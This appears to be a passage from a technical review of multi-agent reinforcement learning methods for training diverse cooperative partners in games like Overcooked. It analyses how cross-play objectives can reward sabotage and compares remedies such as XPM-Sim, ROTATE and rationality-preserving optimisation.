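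Each stored game contains k + 1 states in which the players still have a move to make. A simulated self-play game that starts from the last of these states loses the point, because one player idles. Games that start from earlier states don't lose it, because both copies press R and then work. If half of the simulated self-play games start from cross-play states, sabotage loses 1/(2(k + 1)) of a point on average and avoids a penalty of α. Honest play scores higher only if α is below the value in the table.

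| Presses before the choice | Mixed-play with β = 1 | XPM-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/96 | 1/8 |

When the signal is a single press, XPM-Sim does worse than mixed-play with a β of 1, because only half of its self-play games start from cross-play states, while a β of 1 gives mixed-play full weight. With longer signals, XPM-Sim does much better than mixed-play. Its limit on α still falls as the signal gets longer, but slowly enough that a researcher could train with an α below it.

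Signals that players can repeat at any time remain a problem, because two copies placed in a cross-play state lose only one reward before they recognise each other again. In the earlier example with a button press on each of 30 turns, sabotage is advantageous under XPM-Sim at any α above about 0.03, which is close to the limit of 0.025 for mixed-play with β = 1.

XPM-Sim also does not train in some states that mixed-play covers. In the one-press game, mixed-play starts a quarter of its games with two Ls, a state that neither self-play nor cross-play reaches. This gap is harmless because the new policy never presses L. But if the game had a third button, M, and a stranger pressed it, the partner would be in a state where training had rewarded neither sabotage nor competence. Its behaviour would depend on how its network generalises from the states it has practised in, and it may have learned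 to fail in some of those.

In practice, the sets are also smaller than the definition suggests. A state counts as reachable even if a pair arrives there once in a million games, but the program can only store states that have come up. Its memory also includes games by older versions of the new policy, which may have played differently from the current one.

### The rendezvous test

Loo and colleagues tested the proposition in the four-landmark rendezvous task. At each step, the team earns 1 minus the distance from the players' midpoint to the nearest landmark, minus the distance between the players. The game ends if either player leaves the square, and Loo and colleagues count this as sabotage. The simulator is exact because simple equations describe the movement, so errors in a learned model can't affect the result.

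They trained eight partners with each method and tested each partner with those numbered before it.

| Method | Cross-play games ended by leaving, averaged over partners | The same, averaged over pairings | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 0.59 | 0.63 | 2.12 | −130.65 |
| CoMeDi | 0.09 | 0.18 | 30.67 | −114.01 |
| XPM-Sim | 0.011 | 0.02 | 21.50 | −114.50 |

Loo and colleagues report the rates in the first column. These rates count the first partner as zero, because it has no predecessors, and give the second partner's one pairing as much weight as the eighth partner's seven combined. The second column weights every pairing equally, which doubles CoMeDi's rate.

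All of CoMeDi's exits came from its last two partners, at rates of 17.5% and 57%. XPM-Sim's all came from its seventh partner, at 9%. With only four landmarks, the later partners have none to themselves, so they have the strongest incentive to sabotage. XPM-Sim's advantage over CoMeDi was largest with these partners, which Loo and colleagues attribute to its use of every stored state, whereas mixed-play uses one per game.

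The comparison with LIPO is convincing, because a drop from about 60% to 1 or 2% is too large for details of the set-up to explain. The comparison with CoMeDi is less convincing. Loo and colleagues ran CoMeDi with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, while Sarkar and colleagues recommend a β of 1 with the same α. Giving the mixed-play term a quarter of its recommended weight is likely to leave some sabotage. The learning algorithms also differed, as XPM-Sim's partners learned with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely when good results follow them, while the LIPO and CoMeDi partners learned with a multi-agent version of PPO, which limits the size of each update.

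The exit counts are also hard to interpret, because the published reward formula includes no penalty for leaving the square. The reward is negative whenever the two distances add up to more than 1, as they often do when the players head for different landmarks. Leaving would then stop the losses, so a saboteur could lower the score further by staying inside and keeping away from its partner. Either the environment applies a penalty that the formula omits, or some exits had a cause other than sabotage. In the second case, the count would also miss the more effective kind of sabotage, and XPM-Sim's low rate would be weaker evidence than it appears.

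### The gap in self-play

Loo and colleagues describe XPM-Sim's self-play score as comparable to the other methods' scores. It is far above LIPO's but more than nine points below CoMeDi's. They do not report the spread across training runs, so part of the gap with CoMeDi may be due to chance, but the gap is too large to dismiss without further runs.

The choice of learning algorithm may explain some of it. Another possible reason is that XPM-Sim divides its self-play practice between two kinds of starting state, whereas CoMeDi keeps a full set of self-play games from the normal start and adds mixed-play. In XPM-Sim, practice in recovering from a stranger's moves may therefore replace practice in playing the convention well. If so, changing the share of games that start from each kind of state would raise or lower the self-play score and the sabotage rate together. Reporting results for several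 shares would show how much self-play skill is lost in reducing sabotage, much as Sarkar and colleagues did for β in Balance Beam.

### Learning the simulator

Few tasks have dynamics as simple as those of the rendezvous task. For tasks with more complex dynamics, Loo and colleagues propose XPM-WM, which replaces the exact simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment. They adapted DreamerV3, an existing single-player design, to take in both players' observations and actions.

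The network compresses the two observations into an internal code. From this code and the players' actions, it predicts the next code, the observations, the reward, and whether the game continues. One part of the code describes what both players can see, and a smaller part for each player describes that player's own situation. A policy chooses an action using the shared part and its own player's part.

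Training has two phases. In the first, the program trains the world model together with one self-play policy. In the second, it trains the remaining partners one at a time:

1. Sample stored self-play and cross-play games, and use them to improve the world model.
2. Simulate self-play from states in both sets of games.
3. Find the earlier partner with the highest recent cross-play score, and simulate cross-play with it from stored cross-play states.
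4. Update the new policy with the XPM-Sim objective.
5. From time to time, play new real games, both self-play and cross-play with a randomly chosen earlier partner, and store them.

In Overcooked, each simulation lasts 15 steps of a 400-step game, and a critic estimates the value of what would follow. Fifteen steps are often too few to cook and deliver a soup, so the world model predicts separate events for each player, such as picking up a bowl or putting an ingredient in the pot, and the program gives points for each. When Loo and colleagues had the model predict a single reward instead, training in Coordination Ring produced no useful policy. The method therefore depends on a researcher knowing which intermediate steps matter. The event points presumably count in simulated cross-play too. If so, a new partner scores better on its objective if it doesn't even pick up an onion when playing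 with an outsider.

Earlier partners' policies are fixed, but they take as input the world model's code, which still changes. If the code drifted, an earlier partner would start to misinterpret the state of the kitchen and fail, and the new partner would look incompatible with it only because of the drift. Loo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the code for cross-play states close to what it was when they trained the earlier partner.

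### What the world model saves

Let b be the number of games in a training batch and m the current number of partners in the population. According to Loo and colleagues, each training iteration requires the following number of real games:

| Method | Real games per iteration | With eight partners |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | bm | 8b |
| CoMeDi | b(m + 1) | 9b |
| XPM-WM | b | b |

LIPO requires self-play games and cross-play games with every other partner, and CoMeDi adds a batch of mixed-play games. XPM-WM simulates its training games, so it needs real ones only to keep the world model up to date. It also finds the most compatible earlier partner from stored games instead of playing new ones.

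The first phase needs a lot of data, between 20 and 80 million steps across the five standard Overcooked kitchens. Each further partner then took 2 to 4 million. The method therefore makes sense for a large set of partners but not for two or three. The table also leaves out the computing needed for the simulated games. On a single graphics card, XPM-WM took considerably longer than the other methods to train its first partner, although each further partner added less to its total time than to theirs.

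A world model is most useful where real games are slow or expensive, because a fast, exact simulator can restart from stored states without prediction errors. Overcooked already has such simulators, so the experiments there mainly show that a learned model can work.

### Errors in the world model

Policies trained in a learned model tend to exploit its mistakes. *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, warned that an agent can easily find a policy that scores well in the model but fails in the real environment. This usually happens because the policy visits states that were too rare in the model's training data. Small errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next.

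XPM-WM already follows the standard advice for limiting the damage. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends starting simulations from real states at different points along each recorded game and keeping them short. XPM-Sim's starting states were chosen to prevent sabotage, but they also suit a learned model for this reason. However, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

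Cross-play minimisation lets a policy exploit world-model errors that make a mixed team look worse than it is, as well as those that make its own team look better. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a dropped plate blocks the other cook's path. The new partner could learn to drop plates when paired with outsiders, and its training objective would rise even if real outsiders walked round them. Real cross-play games should eventually correct such an error, but only if the world model learns from them faster than the policy finds new errors to exploit.

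The model may also limit variety because, as Loo and colleagues acknowledge, it may steer new partners towards states that it already predicts well. A new convention has to pass through unfamiliar states, where the first phase provided little data. They expect the limitation to ease as more partners contribute games. That is plausible, but the second or third partner has to find its convention before then.

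Loo and colleagues found some direct evidence of accumulating error when they used world models with a different kind of partner, which earns an extra reward for actions that earlier partners would rarely choose. Computing this reward requires accurate action probabilities for every earlier partner at every simulated state. The resulting partners were less useful for training than those made without a world model, and Loo and colleagues suspect that compounding errors were the reason.

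### Low cross-play scores in Overcooked

Loo and colleagues generated eight partners per method in each of the five standard kitchens. The table gives the average number of dishes served in real games.

| Kitchen | Self-play, LIPO | Self-play, CoMeDi | Self-play, XPM-WM | Cross-play, LIPO | Cross-play, CoMeDi | Cross-play, XPM-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 8.99 | 8.29 | 10.23 | 2.40 | 1.58 | 0.43 |
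| Asymmetric Advantages | 9.07 | 11.23 | 18.28 | 1.76 | 6.80 | 0.83 |
| Coordination Ring | 7.77 | 9.45 | 10.81 | 0.11 | 2.74 | 0.03 |
| Forced Coordination | 10.50 | 8.84 | 14.23 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.47 | 8.94 | 8.25 | 0.36 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| Average | 8.95 | 9.35 | 12.36 | 1.32 | 2.80 | 0.42 |

XPM-WM's partners are the most skilled on average and have the lowest cross-play scores, which Loo and colleagues take as evidence that they are effective and mutually incompatible. The exception is Counter Circuit, where XPM-WM has the lowest self-play score and LIPO has the widest gap between self-play and cross-play.

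But sabotage can also lower cross-play scores, and Loo and colleagues did not count sabotage in Overcooked. In the other experiments, safeguards usually raised cross-play scores, because players who are both trying tend to score something. XPM-WM has a safeguard and LIPO has none, yet XPM-WM's cross-play scores are lower in four of the five kitchens. A heavier penalty could explain this in Forced Coordination, where the penalty weight α was 0.25 for XPM-WM and 0.1 for LIPO, but not in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages or Coordination Ring, where both methods used 0.25.

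The results for the first two kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, are the hardest to explain. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten ordinary self-play agents for each kitchen and paired them with one another. The agents averaged 259 points with their own copies and 257 with other agents in Cramped Room, and 278 in both cases in Asymmetric Advantages. Gessler and colleagues infer that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has everything needed to make soup alone and shares only the pots.

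In Asymmetric Advantages, partners from different teams could fail together even if neither is sabotaging the game. If both cooks have learned only to fill the pots, nobody serves the soup. But there are only a few such roles, so among eight partners, some pairs should be compatible. XPM-WM's partners averaged 18.28 dishes in self-play and 0.83 across all the mixed pairs, so very few of the mixed pairs can have worked well. Sabotage, or at least severe brittleness, seems more likely than clashing roles to explain much of this gap.

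Brittleness is harder to believe for XPM-WM than for other methods, because XPM-WM trains its partners from cross-play states. Gessler and colleagues tested this kind of practice without a cross-play penalty. They stored every tenth state from games between their agents, then trained each agent in self-play starting from those states, and repeated the process ten times. Average cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, though the agents never trained with one another. Practice from stored states evidently helps agents play with unfamiliar partners. In XPM-WM, the penalty seems to have cancelled almost all of this benefit.

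Loo and colleagues' tests with people can't settle whether XPM-WM's partners sabotage, because ego agents trained with LIPO's partners did about as well as those trained with XPM-WM's. A more direct test would pair XPM-WM's Cramped Room partners with ordinary self-play agents that weren't used to train them. Such agents normally cooperate well with strangers in that kitchen, so a partner that failed with all of them would probably be obstructing them. Recordings of the failed games could then show whether the partner was standing in front of the plate dispenser.

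## Must a partner be competent in every state it steers the team into?

XPM-Sim lets partners practise cooperating from cross-play states, but it doesn't guarantee how well the finished partner will do there. ROTATE, by Wang and colleagues, aims to provide that guarantee. It also trains each new partner to expose weaknesses in the current ego agent, rather than to differ from earlier partners. The ego agent then trains with all the partners so far, and the cycle repeats.

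### Cooperative regret

A partner's competence in a state is the average return it earns from there with its best response. The best response is the policy that does best with this partner from every state, including states the two would never reach together. Cooperative regret is the partner's competence minus the average return it earns from the same state with the ego agent. If a partner delivers eight dishes with its best response but five with the ego agent, the regret is three.

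For a fixed group of strangers, minimising the ego agent's average regret is the same as maximising its average return, because its policy doesn't affect their competence. The strangers are unknown during training, so Wang and colleagues aim to minimise the worst regret that any competent partner could cause. They call a partner competent if it and its best response average a return of at least K when they play from the normal start of the game.

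Worst-case regret can't always be brought to zero. Suppose two players each pick up one of two objects at the same moment, and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second. No single ego agent can do as well with both partners as the best response to each.

ROTATE looks for partners that cause high regret. Measured from the start of the game, the quantity to maximise is

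competence − return with the ego agent.

This has the same form as cross-play minimisation with α = 1, so a partner can again gain by sabotaging games, this time with the ego agent.

Maximising regret can even select a partner that is worse for everyone. Wang and colleagues give this example, in which the ego agent chooses A or B and the partner chooses X or Y:

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
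|---|---|---|
| Ego agent chooses A | 5 | 1 |
| Ego agent chooses B | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the ego agent chooses A with probability p. A partner that chooses X causes no regret, because the team earns 5 whichever action the ego agent takes. A partner that chooses Y causes a regret of 1 − p, so it scores higher unless the ego agent always chooses A, even though it limits the team to 1 point when 5 are available.

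### A bound from the start of the game

The first remedy is to reward competence separately. The partner now maximises

regret + w × competence,

with both terms measured from the start of the game and w above zero. Let C_max be the highest competence that any partner can have, and V_min the lowest return to which any partner can hold the ego agent. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues states that every partner that maximises this objective satisfies

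competence ≥ (w × C_max + V_min) / (w + 1).

The bound follows from two inequalities. Regret is never negative, so the most competent partner scores at least w × C_max, and the partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much. The maximising partner's regret is its competence minus its return with the ego agent. That return is at least V_min, so the partner's score is at most (1 + w) × competence − V_min. Setting w to at least (K − V_min)/(C_max − K) guarantees competence of at least K, for any K between V_min and C_max.

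In the matrix example, choosing X scores 5w and choosing Y scores 1 − p + w, so X scores higher when w is above (1 − p)/4. The theorem gives the same threshold for K = 1. Any w above a quarter therefore rules out Y, whatever the ego agent does.

However, the new objective equals (1 + w) × competence − return with the ego agent. Dividing it by 1 + w doesn't change which partner scores highest, and gives cross-play minimisation with α = 1/(1 + w). The competence bound is therefore equivalent to a smaller α. In states that self-play never reaches, refusing to help raises the partner's score at any positive α, so the incentive to sabotage remains.

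### Sabotage as a property of the objective

Earlier accounts describe sabotage as something a trained policy does, except for that of Lauffer and colleagues, who blame the added training objective. Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective. By their definition, an objective gives an incentive to sabotage if a partner can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in states it visits with the ego agent. Becoming incompetent means lowering the return any player could get with this partner from those states.

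Researchers can apply this definition before training anything, without inferring what a policy knows. It also distinguishes sabotage from an unfamiliar convention, such as always walking counterclockwise. But to tell whether a particular incompetent partner is sabotaging or merely brittle, researchers still need tests like the count of unplayable cards in Hanabi.

A game with two rooms shows why competence from the start is not enough. The partner's teammate picks the left or right room, and both players go in. Each then chooses method 1 or method 2 without seeing the other's choice. They earn 10 if their choices match and 4 if they differ. If either player quits instead, they earn nothing. The ego agent always goes right, and it would use method 1 in either room.

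| Partner | In the left room | In the right room | Competence from the start | Return with the ego agent | Regret + w × competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar convention | Method 1 | Method 1 | 10 | 10 | 10w |
| New convention | Method 2 | Method 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 + 10w |
| Saboteur | Method 2 | Quits | 10 | 0 | 10 + 10w |

The saboteur is fully competent from the start, because its best response goes left and uses method 2. It therefore meets any competence threshold the game allows, but it still sabotages every game with the ego agent. It beats the new convention by 4 points at every value of w.

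In this game the ego agent picks the room, but in other games the partner can help create the states in which it refuses to cooperate, as the cook does by putting a plate in an odd place.

### Competence in the states that training visits

ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from states throughout the game. Cross-play states are those the partner visits with the ego agent, and self-play states are those it visits with its best response. The partner maximises the sum of four terms:

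- its average regret over cross-play states
- its average regret over self-play states
- w_X × its average competence over cross-play states
- w_S × its average competence over self-play states.

In the two-room game, each kind of play visits the start and one room. The new convention has a regret of 6 and a competence of 10 in every state, so it scores 12 + 10w_X + 10w_S.

The saboteur's regret is 10 at the start and 6 in the left room, but zero in the right room, because nobody can earn anything with it there. Its regret averages 5 over cross-play states and 8 over self-play states, and its competence averages 5 and 10 respectively, so it scores 13 + 5w_X + 10w_S. The new convention scores higher once w_X is above 0.2. If w_X is zero, the saboteur scores one point higher, and raising w_S doesn't change that.

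Theorem 2 gives a bound for this objective. Let W be w_X + w_S. C_max is now the highest average competence that any partner can have over the states it visits, with cross-play and self-play states weighted by w_X and w_S. V_min is the lowest average return to which any partner can hold the ego agent, counting both kinds of state equally. Every partner that maximises the objective satisfies

average competence ≥ (W × C_max + 2 × V_min) / (W + 2).

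The average on the left gives cross-play states a weight of w_X + 1 and self-play states a weight of w_S + 1. As in the previous proof, some partner earns at least W × C_max from the competence terms alone, and its regret can't be negative, so the best score is at least that high. Writing regret as competence minus the return with the ego agent gives the bound. The theorem assumes that the ego agent is fixed, that the partner maximises the objective exactly, and that neither weight is negative and at least one is positive.

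With both weights at 4, the bound in the two-room game is 8. The saboteur averages 7.5, so it can't be the best partner. If the weights are equal, the theorem rules out the saboteur only when they are above 3, although the new convention already scores higher on the objective at much lower weights.

The guarantee covers an average, so a partner may still be useless in a few of the states it visits. It also doesn't cover states that training never visits. For example, a partner might use method 2 in the right room and quit in the left. Its best response goes right, as the ego agent does, so neither self-play nor cross-play enters the left room. This partner scores the same as the new convention, but a stranger who went left with it would score nothing.

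### How ROTATE trains a partner

At the start of each cycle, the program creates a new partner and a new best response from scratch and freezes the ego agent. It then repeatedly collects four kinds of game:

1. The partner plays with its best response from the normal start.
2. The partner plays with the ego agent from the normal start.
3. The partner plays with its best response from states sampled from the second kind of game.
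4. The partner plays with the ego agent from states sampled from the first kind.

The best response learns to score well in the first and third kinds of game. The partner learns to raise the score in those and lower it in the other two. Because each pairing also starts from states the other reached, a partner is less likely to find a state that only one kind of game reaches.

In the first two kinds of game, the program also treats every state as the start of a new game made up of the remaining actions. The tenth action therefore counts ten times as much as the first, because it belongs to ten of these games.

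Once the partner is trained, it joins a stored population. The ego agent trains with partners drawn at random from the whole population, so it doesn't forget how to play with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues repeated this cycle 20 or 30 times, depending on the task.

### Tests against weaker objectives

The most direct test uses the five-step game with the harmful action S, which a player choosing at random would pick a third of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged the probability of S over all the histories after which the game is still going:

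| Objective | Weights | Average probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| Competence from the start only | w = 5 | 0.21 |
| Competence in visited states | w_X = 0, w_S = 5 | 0.08 |
| Competence in visited states | w_X = 3, w_S = 0 | 0 |

With w at 5, the first objective is cross-play minimisation with α at one sixth, and much sabotage remains. As in the two-room game, rewarding competence in cross-play states works best. Rewarding it only in self-play states works better than the two-room game suggests, perhaps because a neural network that learns to avoid S after some histories also avoids it after similar ones.

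Wang and colleagues also compared the objectives in six larger tasks. Five were the standard Overcooked kitchens. The sixth was Level-Based Foraging, in which two players on a seven-by-seven grid must stand next to a piece of food and pick it up together. In every task except Asymmetric Advantages, the full objective produced better ego agents than plain regret measured from the start of the episode.

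Adding the competence bound from the start narrowed the gap in four of the six tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that this simpler bound is enough to reduce sabotage in these benchmarks, but expect the full objective to do better in a broader range of tasks. The proofs and the small game therefore support requiring competence in every visited state more strongly than the Overcooked results do.

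They then compared ROTATE with other methods, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar test partners per task. Some partners came from ordinary self-play, some were handwritten, and some came from BRDiv, Rahman et al.'s method. The table gives the ego agents' average scores, measured as the percentage of food eaten in foraging and points in Overcooked, where a dish is worth 20.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | BRDiv | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
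|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.2 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 100.3 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 175.0 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 44.8 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 66.8 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 87.2 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

PAIRED trains partners to maximise regret from the start, with no competence term. Minimax Return trains them only to minimise the ego agent's score. Minimax Return did well only in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, so a hostile partner can't do much damage and the ego agent learned to work by itself. It came last in Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination, where a player can achieve nothing alone.

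The results of these comparisons depend on more than the objective. PAIRED keeps no population of earlier partners, and CoMeDi produced only ten partners in the number of training steps that ROTATE used to produce 20 or 30. ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi is also uncertain in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, because the interval for the probability that a ROTATE run beats a CoMeDi run includes one half. Wang and colleagues also tuned the BRDiv test partners not to be too adversarial, in keeping with their assumption of good faith.

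### Signs of sabotage in the finished partners

Wang and colleagues grouped the Counter Circuit partners by behaviour and watched a typical game from each group. They found seven conventions, including passing onions over the counter, receiving them, and making whole soups alone. They saw no blocking, hoarding or interference with deliveries.

They also looked for handshakes by replacing a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. If a partner stops cooperating after one wrong move, its score should drop suddenly. In Counter Circuit, the average score instead fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 136.0 at 20%, 102.3 at 50% and 16.3 at 100%.

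This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scores are averages over all the partners. If each partner's score dropped suddenly at a different point, the average could still fall smoothly. Random moves may also fail to trigger sabotage that depends on something the ego agent regularly does.

Two of the 30 foraging partners did nothing and scored zero with everyone. Neither comes close to maximising the objective, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Training can therefore fail to find the kind of partner the theorem describes.

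### Imperfect best responses

The theorems assume exact best responses, but ROTATE has to learn them. It trains a new best response with every partner, which takes a lot of computation, and a poor one makes the partner look less competent than it is. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth cycle, so the ego agent did better with each new partner than the partner's supposed best response did. That is impossible with an exact best response, and both proofs rely on regret never being negative. Wang and colleagues attribute the result partly to too little training per cycle.

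To check the best responses, they trained new ones for five Counter Circuit partners with twice as many steps. The new ones scored only 0.9 points higher on average, but individual differences ranged from 29.1 points lower to 23.4 higher. The two averages could also be close because both are too low. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark from the same university, found that learning a best response from scratch tends to underestimate what is possible with a partner.

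The update rule is also approximate. Each update treats the states the partner visits and its best response as fixed, although changing the partner's policy changes both. Wang and colleagues expect the error to be small because each update is small and they collect new games before the next round.

The third and fourth kinds of game also require extra simulation, and ROTATE's implementation needs an environment that can restart from a chosen state. But each new partner plays only with its best response and the ego agent, so, unlike in LIPO and CoMeDi, the work per partner does not increase as the population grows.

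### Partners who are weak in places

Some strangers really are incompetent in part of a task. In the two-room game, a person might not know how to use the equipment in the right room. The ego agent should go left with this person. The saboteur behaves the same way, so training with it could teach the ego agent to do this. ROTATE's competence terms discourage both kinds of partner, because the terms depend only on what a partner can achieve in a state, regardless of the reason.

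This partner also meets the original definition of competence, which depends only on the score from the start. The final objective is therefore narrower than the problem Wang and colleagues set out to solve, which was to do well with every partner that is competent from the start. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why competence in cross-play states should help the ego agent learn. They argue on practical grounds that an ego agent learns little from a partner it cannot succeed with whatever it does, and is unlikely to meet such a partner in a test.

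Requiring more competence doesn't always help. Higher weights generally raised the ego agent's score with its training partners, but with the test partners, intermediate weights worked best in three kitchens (Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination) and higher weights worked best in the other three tasks. For Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues set both weights to 10, the highest value they tried. Since regret already counts competence once, each point earned with the best response counts eleven times as much as a point denied to the ego agent. A partner trained this way has little reason to sabotage, but also little reason to adopt a new convention that would lower its own score even slightly.

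## Can sabotage survive when agents cannot identify their partner?

Mixed-play and ADVERSITY both stop a policy from reliably telling whether its partner is a copy of itself or an outsider. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because training can reward sabotage even when a policy treats every partner the same way. They show this with a one-move game in which both players choose before observing anything.

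### An action that is worse with every partner

One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same moment. They share the reward in the table.

| | Column C | Column D | Column E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A convention here is a pair of choices, one for each seat. Suppose the existing convention is row B with column E, which earns 1. The natural alternative is row A with column C, which also earns 1. A team whose players follow different conventions earns 0 whichever player takes which seat, so cross-play minimisation is meant to produce a set with both conventions.

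Column D is strictly dominated by column C, meaning that C earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 0.1 more if the partner picks row A and 1 more if the partner picks row B. A player trying to maximise the shared reward would never pick D, but the training objective can favour it. The next table compares three candidates for the second convention, with cross-play averaged over both seatings.

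| New convention | Self-play | Cross-play with B and E | Objective | Objective at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and E (a copy) | 1 | 1 | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 + 0.5α | 1.15 |

Swapping C for D costs 0.1 in self-play and lowers cross-play by 0.5, so it pays once α exceeds 0.2.

This sabotage does not require a handshake, because the new column player also picks D with its own teammate. The earlier formula for handshakes, (s − αx) × v, applies when a helpful action adds the same amount v with every partner. In that case, if an observation is equally common in self-play and cross-play, helping raises the objective at any α below 1. In this game, however, choosing C over D adds 0.1 in self-play and 1 in the half of cross-play games where the new policy has the column seat. It therefore changes the objective by 0.1 − 0.5α, which is negative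 when α is above 0.2. Hiding the partner's moves, as Blind Bandits does, rules out handshakes but not every kind of sabotage.

Two teams that train together can sabotage each other even when their agents cannot identify their partners. In a second game from Lauffer and colleagues, row A has payoffs of 1, 0.9, −1 and 0 for columns C to F, and row B has payoffs of 0, −1, 0.9 and 1. Without sabotage, the first team plays A with C and the second plays B with F. If the first team switches to D and the second to E, each still scores 0.9 in self-play, but cross-play falls from 0 to −1 in both pairings. Each team's objective, self-play minus α times cross-play, changes from 1 to 0.9 + α, so an α just above 0.1 is enough for both teams to gain from switching together.

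A low α would prevent all this, but it can also prevent honest variety. Suppose that in the first game A with C scored 0.7 instead of 1, and A with D scored 0.6. The honest new convention would then beat a copy of the old one only if α is above 0.3, and beat the version with D only if α is below 0.2, so no value of α selects it.

### What mixed-play can do in one step

CoMeDi's published procedure draws the length of the unrewarded first phase from 1 to T, the number of steps in the game. In a one-step game, that phase takes up the whole game, so mixed-play yields no data.

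A researcher could change the procedure to allow the switch before the first move. Mixed-play would then be ordinary self-play with extra weight β, and the threshold for α would move from 0.2 to 0.2(1 + β). At the general defaults that Sarkar and colleagues suggest, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the convention with D would still score higher, at 2.05 to 2. Repeating the game for many rounds, with players who cannot see earlier ones, gives the published procedure some data, but the threshold only approaches 0.2(1 + β/2).

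Lauffer and colleagues conclude that no amount of confusion about the partner can prevent sabotage in such games. Strictly, a large enough β does prevent it in the modified procedure, since at an α of 0.5, D is no longer advantageous once β is above 1.5. But raising β only has the same effect as lowering α, so it does not help in the version where the honest convention scores 0.7.

The objection also applies to ROTATE, which does not depend on hiding the partner's identity. Suppose the ego agent always picks row B. A partner that picks D has a competence of 0.9, because the best response to D is row A, and it causes a regret of 1.9. A partner that picks C has a competence of 1 and causes a regret of 1. D scores higher on ROTATE's full objective unless the two competence weights add up to more than 18. Because D is nearly as competent as C, requiring competence does little to discourage a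 partner from picking D.

All these examples rely on an action that does little harm with the policy's own teammate and much more with an outsider. Many harmful actions lack this difference. For example, playing a Hanabi card that is certain to fail loses a life with any partner, which may be why such plays almost disappeared under ADVERSITY.

Sarkar and colleagues' explanation of the self-play points lost in Balance Beam at β = 0.25 suggests the milder kind of sabotage, but imperfect training explains the loss at least as well. The version with β = 0.5 scored 0.192 more in self-play and only 0.104 more in cross-play. At α = 0.3, that cross-play difference is worth only about 0.03 points.

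### The rationality constraint

Lauffer and colleagues propose rationality-preserving policy optimisation, which keeps the adversarial objective but requires each policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

If the partner in the first game picks row A with probability p, C earns p, E earns 1 − p and D earns 1.9p − 1. C is best when p is above one half, and E is best when p is below it. D always earns at least 0.1 less than C, so it is not a best response to any partner. With D excluded, A with C is the best new convention at any positive α. In the version where A with C has a payoff of 0.7, it is still the best new convention provided α is above 0.3.

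Another small game shows why this should help an agent learning from its partner. The learner picks row A or B, and an adversary picks column C, D or E to try to lower the score. Row A scores 1, 0 and −1 against C, D and E, and row B scores 0, 1 and −1. Without the constraint, the adversary always picks E, and the learner has nothing to learn because it loses a point whatever it does. With the constraint, the adversary has to use C or D. If the learner favours row A, the adversary picks D, and the learner can improve by choosing B more often. The two players settle where the learner picks each row half the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

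In longer games, the constraint is much weaker than it sounds. In the press-and-work game, for example, every policy earns zero with a partner that always idles, so every policy is a best response to that partner, including one that uses a handshake. Ruling out lazy partners would not help, because the handshaking policy is also a best response to its own copy. The two copies always press R, so their rule of idling after an L never lowers their score.

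Read literally, the constraint also excludes nothing in Cramped Room, the small Overcooked kitchen. If one cook blocks the plate dispenser for the whole game, nobody can serve soup, so every policy for the other cook is a best response. Wang and colleagues identified a similar gap in competence thresholds, which also depend only on a partner's score from the start of the game.

The constraint therefore rules out strictly dominated actions in one-move games, but it doesn't fully explain why the resulting algorithm avoids handshakes and blocking. Part of the reason must be how the algorithm trains its agents.

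### Steering with manipulators

It would be hard to check during training whether a policy is a best response to some partner. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, instead gives each agent a practice partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to raise the shared reward in its games with the manipulator. The manipulator is trained on the adversarial objective, which it can affect only by changing what the agent learns.

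In the first game, a manipulator can teach a column player to pick C by playing row A, or E by playing row B, but it cannot teach the player to pick D.

To choose its behaviour, a manipulator has to anticipate how the agent will learn from it. The technique for doing this, called opponent shaping, works backwards through the agent's own learning step. One update goes as follows:

1. Copy every agent.
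2. Let the copies play with the manipulators, and update the copies to score higher. Repeat this for a chosen number of lookahead steps.
3. Let the updated copies play with themselves and with one another, and calculate their self-play score minus α times their cross-play score.
4. Adjust each manipulator so that the learning in step 2 would have produced a higher value in step 3.
5. Update the real agents by one ordinary step towards a higher score with their manipulators.

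After training, Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators and keep the agents. They call the version for cross-play minimisation AD-RPG and set α to 0.25.

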